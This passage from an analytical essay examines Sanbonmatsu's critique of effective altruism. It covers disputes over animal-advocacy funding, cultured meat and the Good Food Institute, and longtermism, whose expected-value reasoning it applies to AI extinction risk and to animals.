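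Chappell objects that none of the book's authors seriously weighs these harms against the gains to animals. He compares the book to Frédéric Bastiat's satirical petition in which candlemakers ask for protection from the sun. He thinks activists have lost grants to better-funded rivals and present this loss as the donors' moral failing.

It is fair to challenge Sanbonmatsu's word "stifled". To support it, he would have to show that grassroots groups lost money or volunteers they would otherwise have had, and that their work would have done more for animals than the work that replaced it. Several contributors accept that effective altruists brought "substantial new attention and funding" to animal causes, so a small group's share of the total funding can shrink while its budget stays the same.

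But Chappell is too quick to treat this as a dispute about activists' funding. Donors who decide which groups grow also influence what the public hears about animals. If the groups they favour tell people that killing is acceptable when done gently, and Sanbonmatsu is right about the effect, some of the harm falls on animals. That harm belongs in the comparison Chappell asks for, and he doesn't estimate it either.

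Pettigrew found a better argument for funding local groups, one that effective altruists could accept on their own terms, in the chapters by Sanders and Simone de Lima. Both point out that campaigns for imitation meat will probably change little in poor communities of colour in the United States or outside Brazil's cities, because the products are expensive and nearby shops don't stock them. People who live there are likely to know this, but a charity evaluator may not. Pettigrew thinks other evidence is still needed, because the causes of social problems are hard to see even for the people those problems harm.

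Francione is impatient with the dispute. He thinks that most of the contributors want a share of the money for their own reforms, and that the advocacy animals need costs very little. For example, volunteers can hand out vegan food at a weekly market and talk to whoever stops.

### Cultured meat and the Good Food Institute

Promoters of cultured meat, which is grown from animal cells without slaughter, used to call it "clean meat". On the campaign website *Clean Meat Hoax*, Sanbonmatsu (2019) accused the leading promoters of "perpetrating a fraud on the public".

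His chief target was the Good Food Institute, a nonprofit that promotes both cultured meat and plant-based imitations. Its founder, Bruce Friedrich, is a former vice president of PETA who, Sanbonmatsu says, also founded two venture capital funds in the field. Sanbonmatsu quoted an officer of one of these funds telling a potential partner, "We will be rich, no matter what." The institute had helped arrange investments in cultured meat from Cargill, Tyson and Perdue, three of the largest companies in American agribusiness. Sanbonmatsu thought these companies wanted a wider range of "protein" products and had no intention of giving up slaughter.

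He also said that promoters of cultured meat exaggerated its environmental benefits, mocked vegans in interviews and improved the reputations of companies that kill billions of animals. He objected that producers used fetal bovine serum, a growth medium made from the blood of unborn calves. Above all, he thought the campaign taught people that they need flesh, when a plant-based diet was the simplest way to a sustainable and ethical food system.

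Some of these complaints are serious, but few amount to fraud. The investor's remark is evidence of his motives, but very little evidence of what the technology will do to farms. The ties to meat companies could help end animal farming or leave it in place. If cultured meat became cheaper than slaughtered meat, Tyson would have a reason to close its chicken sheds. If it stayed expensive, Tyson would sell it to a few customers and keep the sheds open. Sanbonmatsu may be right that the companies expected it to stay expensive, but their money could still have been helping to make it cheaper.

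Sanbonmatsu particularly disliked Friedrich's picture of the future. At a public discussion at Stanford, Friedrich predicted that cultured meat would replace conventional animal farming, leaving people to choose between cultured meat and meat from small, high-welfare farms. His prediction left out plant-based diets. Yet by Sanbonmatsu's own estimate, high-welfare farms supplied only 2 or 3 percent of the meat Americans ate. If Friedrich's prediction came true, nearly all the slaughter in the country would stop. The remaining farms would have a good reputation, but they would be a small industry and much easier to abolish than the present one.

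Friedrich has defended his strategy by saying that nothing else can reduce the number of animals people slaughter. In his view, welfare reforms only remove the worst abuses, and years of urging people to change their diets have not stopped the steady growth in meat production. Cultured meat might fail too, but he thinks no other plan has any chance of success.

Sanbonmatsu largely shares the premise. He told Stallwood that the animal movement "has failed", with meat consumption per person at a record high, and cited an *Atlantic* article reporting that interest in plant-based food had rapidly waned. This is awkward for his 2019 campaign, in which he accused Friedrich of "snatching defeat from the jaws of potential victory" at a time of growing interest in veganism. The victory didn't come, and cultured meat is unlikely to be the reason, since hardly anyone could buy it.

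But Friedrich's conclusion doesn't follow either. Past failures show that persuading people to eat differently is hard, but they don't show that it has no chance of working. His own plan also looks less promising than it did. *Cultivating doubt* (2025) describes how its author chose to do doctoral research on cultured meat out of optimism, then became much more ambivalent over the next two years. It also notes that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had expressed scepticism.

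Even if the products sold well, Radzin notes, they might not replace meat. Drawing on Michele Simon's chapter in the anthology, she says that people often buy imitation meat instead of other plant-based food. She adds that when Burger King sells a meatless burger, a family with one vegetarian child no longer has to find another restaurant. The child eats the meatless burger and everyone else has beef, whereas at an Italian restaurant the whole family might have ordered pasta. How often this happens is an empirical question, and she offers the example only as a reason for doubt.

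Sanbonmatsu nevertheless accepts a role for vegan products. He told Wadiwel that people need palatable alternatives to help wean them off meat, eggs and dairy, and on the Sentientism podcast he said he was glad of Beyond Meat burgers "as a transitional object". The psychoanalyst Donald Winnicott used the phrase for a blanket or toy that helps a child become less dependent on its mother. But Sanbonmatsu rejects the idea that shopping will free animals, and says that for every new vegan product there are a hundred new animal ones.

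This makes it harder to see why cultured meat is so much worse than plant-based meat. Sanbonmatsu says that someone who switches to cultured meat because it is tastier or cheaper still has contempt for animals, but the same is true of someone who buys a Beyond burger for its taste. A burger made from peas does at least show that people can do without flesh, but a manufacturer who makes it look and taste like beef does little to challenge the appeal of beef.

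Hochschartner thinks cheap cultured meat could change attitudes, because people who no longer depend on slaughter would have less reason to defend it. As Sanbonmatsu himself observes, people have heard good arguments against killing animals for nearly 3,000 years, so something other than argument must make them more receptive. Hochschartner's view is quite plausible if Sanbonmatsu is right that people avoid the truth about meat out of bad faith, since cultured meat would leave them less to avoid. Hochschartner was pleased to find that *The Omnivore's Deception* appears to drop the moral case against cultured meat and focus mainly on whether it will ever arrive.

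### A movement without a base

Sanbonmatsu's alternative is a mass movement for both socialism and animal liberation, though he acknowledges the obstacles. Animals can't strike as workers can, and the people who speak for them are a tiny minority with no strategic place in the economy. He told Wadiwel that the movement has "no social base to speak of", and said it appears that "we lack a plausible account of how animal liberation is to be achieved".

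Sanbonmatsu wants more than converting people to veganism one at a time, because he thinks the system would survive many more conversions than are likely to happen. Francione offers a calculation in favour of individual conversion: if the world's estimated 90 million vegans each persuaded one person a year, and the converts did the same, everyone would be vegan in about seven years. He admits this is unlikely. Sanbonmatsu looks to the left for allies, but he also says that most leftists are hostile to animal rights, that the labour movement is weak, and that working-class men have long associated meat and hunting with masculinity.

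These admissions weaken his case against the reformers. He faults them for accepting the world as it is, but he can't yet describe how his own strategy would change it. Meanwhile, giving up campaigns against cages and crates would definitely harm the animals in them. That harm would be justified if reforms really blocked the way to liberation, but the evidence for that claim is missing.

Sanbonmatsu answers that ecological crisis may create an opening. He argues that animal farming and fishing are destroying the conditions for life on Earth, including human life, so people will have reasons of their own to end both.

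Yet he observes in the same interview that the fire has already started. He says most people still find the idea of a plant-based diet outrageous, even with ecosystems in free fall and after the worst pandemic in a century. Farmers in Europe and the United States have responded to limits on carbon emissions by joining far-right parties. A government worried about the climate could also encourage people to eat chicken instead of beef. That would cut emissions but kill far more animals, since it takes more than a hundred chickens to supply as much meat as one steer. Sanbonmatsu recognizes that self-interest won't be enough and says the movement must also defend every animal's right to life, which would mean persuading people who, by his own account, would rather not know.

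## Longtermism and the turn toward AI risk

Sanbonmatsu thinks ecological collapse is the most important emergency, but many effective altruists worry more that artificial intelligence (AI) or an engineered disease will wipe out humanity. Their usual reason for putting these risks ahead of poverty and factory farming is longtermism. Crary (2023) writes in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* that the Oxford philosophers MacAskill and Toby Ord began using the term as the movement's modest budget grew to more than $400 million a year.

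### The argument and its arithmetic

MacAskill's case in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) has three premises: future people count morally, there could be very many of them, and people today can affect their lives. He supports the first with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a hiker drops a piece of glass that may cut a child. Dropping it is equally wrong whether the child comes along next week or in a hundred years.

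Someone could accept all three premises and conclude only that governments should store nuclear waste carefully. The stronger version of longtermism, which makes the far future the main moral priority, depends on numerical estimates.

Suppose that a billion people are alive at any one time for the next billion years, and that each lives for a hundred years. That makes 10¹⁶ future lives. If humanity dies out this century, almost none of those people will live. A project that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million is then worth 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10¹⁰ lives in expectation. That is ten billion, more than the number of people now alive, even though the project has only a one-in-a-million chance of making any difference.

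In the earlier example, $1 million of bed nets prevents 200 deaths. A $1 million grant for reducing extinction risk does better if it lowers the risk by more than 200 ÷ 10¹⁶, or one in 50 trillion. Nobody can measure or rule out a change that small. The potential future population is so large that the grant seems the better choice before anyone has looked at what it would pay for.

But the grant might also raise the risk, for example by helping a company build a dangerous system sooner. If it is equally likely to raise or lower the risk by the same amount, its expected benefit is zero, however many people might live in the future. So longtermists still need evidence that their projects lower the risk on balance, which is hard to get for an event that has never happened.

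Pettigrew, who defends much of effective altruism, kept giving to GiveWell's charities when the movement turned to longtermism and wrote an argument against the change. In his review of the anthology, he also questions which futures go into these calculations. He says the scenarios effective altruists discuss most come from science fiction or from a few prominent people, and that nobody has a good account of what a fair sample of possible futures would be.

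### What Sanbonmatsu says about longtermism

Weltman calls longtermism the most "practically objectionable" part of effective altruism. He writes that only Sanbonmatsu's chapter discusses it in detail, apart from the editors' coda, which covers it in very broad terms, but he doesn't describe Sanbonmatsu's argument. He brings up AI only when discussing Matthew Halteman's chapter, which mentions the millions of dollars that effective altruists have given to highly educated, affluent people working on AI. Neither Weltman nor Pettigrew reports any claim by Sanbonmatsu about AI.

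Two of the passages Chappell quotes from the chapter bear on longtermism. In one, Sanbonmatsu complains that effective altruists wrongly put "existential threats" among the biggest problems, and in the other he forecasts total collapse. These are hard to reconcile, because a collapse that starved billions of people would itself be an existential threat. Sanbonmatsu's disagreement with longtermists therefore seems to be more about which catastrophe is coming and what will cause it than about whether preventing one should come first.

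If Sanbonmatsu is right about capitalism, the three premises give longtermists a very strong reason to oppose it. On the figures above, a movement that lowered the chance of the collapse he warns of by one in a million would be worth ten billion lives, assuming the collapse would kill everyone. Longtermists also have a more general reason to distrust markets, since people who haven't been born yet can't buy anything.

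Sanbonmatsu might not welcome this support. The same arithmetic would serve any movement that can describe a large enough catastrophe, including ones he detests.

### Counting people who do not exist yet

In a conversation with Sentientism, Sanbonmatsu complained that utilitarians treat beings "almost like vessels" of suffering. He saw the same problem in effective altruists' "tendency towards quantitative reasoning", and mentioned MacAskill by name. Counting ten billion expected lives may look like an extreme case of this problem, since nobody could know any of these people as individuals.

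But reification, in the sense of treating a living being as a thing, requires a living being, and possible people aren't alive. Officials who limit carbon emissions for the sake of people in 2150 also have to think of those people as a number, and this shows no lack of respect. Sanbonmatsu says that people can care about strangers they will never meet, and that he would be horrified to learn of a creature suffering on another planet. It would be odd if people could empathize with that creature but not with people living in the next century. He therefore has little reason to reject the first premise.

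The complaint about vessels works better against the step from caring about future people to wanting more of them. That step follows if people are valued as containers for happiness, because more people could hold more of it. But someone who values people as individuals may think that we owe a great deal to anyone who will live and nothing to merely possible people who never will. On this view, extinction would be terrible for the people it killed, but the 10¹⁶ lives that never began would add nothing to the loss.

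That view makes it harder to explain why parents should avoid conceiving a child who would live in constant pain, since it gives a merely possible child no claim to a good life. But Sanbonmatsu has a particular reason to find the view attractive. Defenders of small farms sometimes say that their pigs would never have existed otherwise, and that a short, pleasant life is better than none. This argument and the longtermist's calculation both assume that an extra good life makes the world better, even though nobody would have missed it. Sanbonmatsu could reject that assumption for both pigs and people. If he instead accepted it but insisted that it never justifies killing, he would have no objection to counting the 10¹⁶ future lives.

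Reification can also mean treating an arrangement that people maintain as a fact of nature, and this sense applies more directly to AI. Unlike the chance of an asteroid hitting the Earth this year, the chance of an AI catastrophe depends on what companies choose to build and what governments allow. Someone who quotes that chance like a weather forecast, and asks only which research would lower it, is taking other people's decisions as given. Sanbonmatsu could fairly ask why anyone has to build the system. Longtermists can ask this too, and can compare a campaign to stop the companies from building it with research on making their products safer. The earlier worry about funding also applies here if many longtermists work for those companies or depend on their money.

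### Animals in the long run

Longtermists usually put their argument in terms of people. Heather Browning and Walter Veit (2025) find that longtermists have neglected animals, but they address the problem within longtermism rather than reject the view. The argument's first premise is not limited to humans, since a pig in 2300 will be able to suffer as much as a pig can now. Pettigrew's definition of longtermism already includes animals in the far future.

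Longtermist reasoning can also be applied to animals. In Sentientism's *Have We Fallen for the Greatest Deception?*, Sanbonmatsu said that people kill about 80 billion land animals and almost three trillion marine animals a year for food. If the killing of land animals continues at this rate for a thousand years, the total will be 80 trillion. A campaign that added a one-in-a-million chance of ending it now and for good would spare 80 million animals in expectation. On this reasoning, lasting changes in how the law and the public regard animals could be worth far more than slightly larger cages. Sanbonmatsu wants something close to these lasting changes, although he would reject this way of arguing for them.

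A harder problem is whether humanity's survival would be good for animals. People now kill about ten land animals a year for every person alive, or 1,000 over a hundred-year life. If that continued, the ten billion expected lives in the first illustration would mean slaughtering ten trillion land animals. Anyone who values animals as Sanbonmatsu does would have trouble counting this as a gain.

MacAskill is fairly pessimistic about the lives animals lead, but he still expects the future to be good. His main reason is that people sometimes do things because they are good but rarely do things because they are bad. He says most atrocities are side effects or means to something else. Factory farming makes this argument less reassuring, because billions of hens suffer as a side effect of producing cheap eggs, even though few farmers want them to suffer.

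Sanbonmatsu is much gloomier. In the earlier interview, he told Sentientism that he sees no "learning curve" in human history, and borrowed the philosopher Theodor Adorno's image of a path from the slingshot to the atom bomb. He doesn't conclude that humanity should die out, but he thinks people can save themselves only if they learn to treat other animals differently. A longtermist could agree that improving the future matters as much as making sure there is one.

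There is still some concern for animals in the movement. In the later conversation, the podcast's host told Sanbonmatsu that a recent effective altruism conference in London had served 1,700 people only plant-based food. Sanbonmatsu said he would give them "one cheer".

### Machines and "the animal"

In the 2023 interview that he and Wadiwel published, Sanbonmatsu said that popular enthusiasm for "intelligent" machines expresses corporate and military investment in robots and AI. He also called it the psychological complement to the disappearance of other species: "Love of the machine is the flipside of our hatred of 'the animal.'" The interview doesn't discuss longtermism.

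Sanbonmatsu was drawing on the psychoanalyst Wilhelm Reich, who thought that humans go to great lengths to forget that they are animals. A species that despises its own animal nature might well prefer the company of machines. Sanbonmatsu's evidence is that people have grown attached to their digital devices while exterminating other forms of life, which he says is "no coincidence". But many things have happened at the same time as mass extinction. People have also become very attached to their cats and dogs, which nobody would take as a sign that they hate animals.

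Even if he is right, his claim is about culture and doesn't establish whether AI is dangerous. People who fear that AI will kill everyone don't obviously love the machine, and the investment he describes could give them more reason to worry, because companies competing for profit and armies competing for advantage may release systems before they understand them. Sanbonmatsu joined the movement against nuclear weapons in college, and he presumably didn't think the bomb's military origins made it safer.

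In *Doing good in an age of big tech and declining democracy*, Crary (2026) calls longtermism the "main ideological instrument" of companies trying to build machines with human intelligence in all or most domains. Her charge differs from Sanbonmatsu's remark, which is about why the wider culture finds such machines appealing.

Sanbonmatsu also told Sentientism that machines will never be conscious because consciousness is neither information nor a physical process. His reason was that "we know it is" something else, which is a weak argument. He accepts that a physical process makes his own consciousness possible, so he needs to explain why a process in a computer could never do the same.

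If he is right, some longtermist totals of future welfare would shrink. *The toxic ideology of longtermism* notes that some of the descendants longtermists hope to protect are digital, and digital descendants without experiences would have no welfare to count. The 10¹⁶ lives in the illustration would still count, since they are ordinary human lives. AI would also be no less dangerous, since something without experiences can still kill people, as a virus can.

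When Sanbonmatsu discusses AI directly, he is concerned with what it does to people's thinking. In *AI and the Defense of the Humanities*, Sanbonmatsu (2025) reports that one in five students in a philosophy class used AI to cheat on their final papers, just after the class discussed the trial and death of Socrates. He tells his students that if they let a machine think for them, they lose the chance to become capable of independent judgment. He doesn't discuss extinction in the essay. In the later Sentientism interview, he said that AI was already making misinformation worse. This matters for his politics because he wants a movement that educates the public, and he complained that people now watch a YouTube influencer and think they know what is going on.

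### The danger to people alive now

Someone can reject everything longtermists say about the far future and still think AI risk deserves a lot of money. About eight billion people are alive today. If a project reduces by one in a million the chance that a catastrophe kills them all, it saves 8,000 lives in expectation, not counting future generations. At the earlier rate of 200 deaths prevented per $1 million, saving that many people with bed nets would cost $40 million.

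So if the project costs less than $40 million, it does more for people alive now than spending the same money on the bed nets would. If it costs $4 billion, it does a hundredth as much good for them as the bed nets would, and only the lives of future people could justify the expense. Longtermism therefore affects the choice only when reducing the risk is expensive, because a donor who cares only about the present generation should also pay for it when it is cheap.

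This argument still needs evidence that AI could kill everyone and that people can reduce the risk. A 1 percent chance of extinction within ten years would mean 80 million expected deaths, about as many people as died in the Second World War. If the chance is one in a billion, the expected number is eight, and the money should go elsewhere. Critics can dispute the probability or argue that safety research doesn't reduce it. But objections to counting possible people don't apply, because the argument only counts people who already exist.

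Sanbonmatsu could take the risk from AI seriously without becoming an effective altruist. He already believes that companies competing for profit are destroying the conditions for life on Earth, and he wants democratic control of the economy. If AI is as dangerous as some effective altruists fear, the companies building it should be among the first he wants the public to control.
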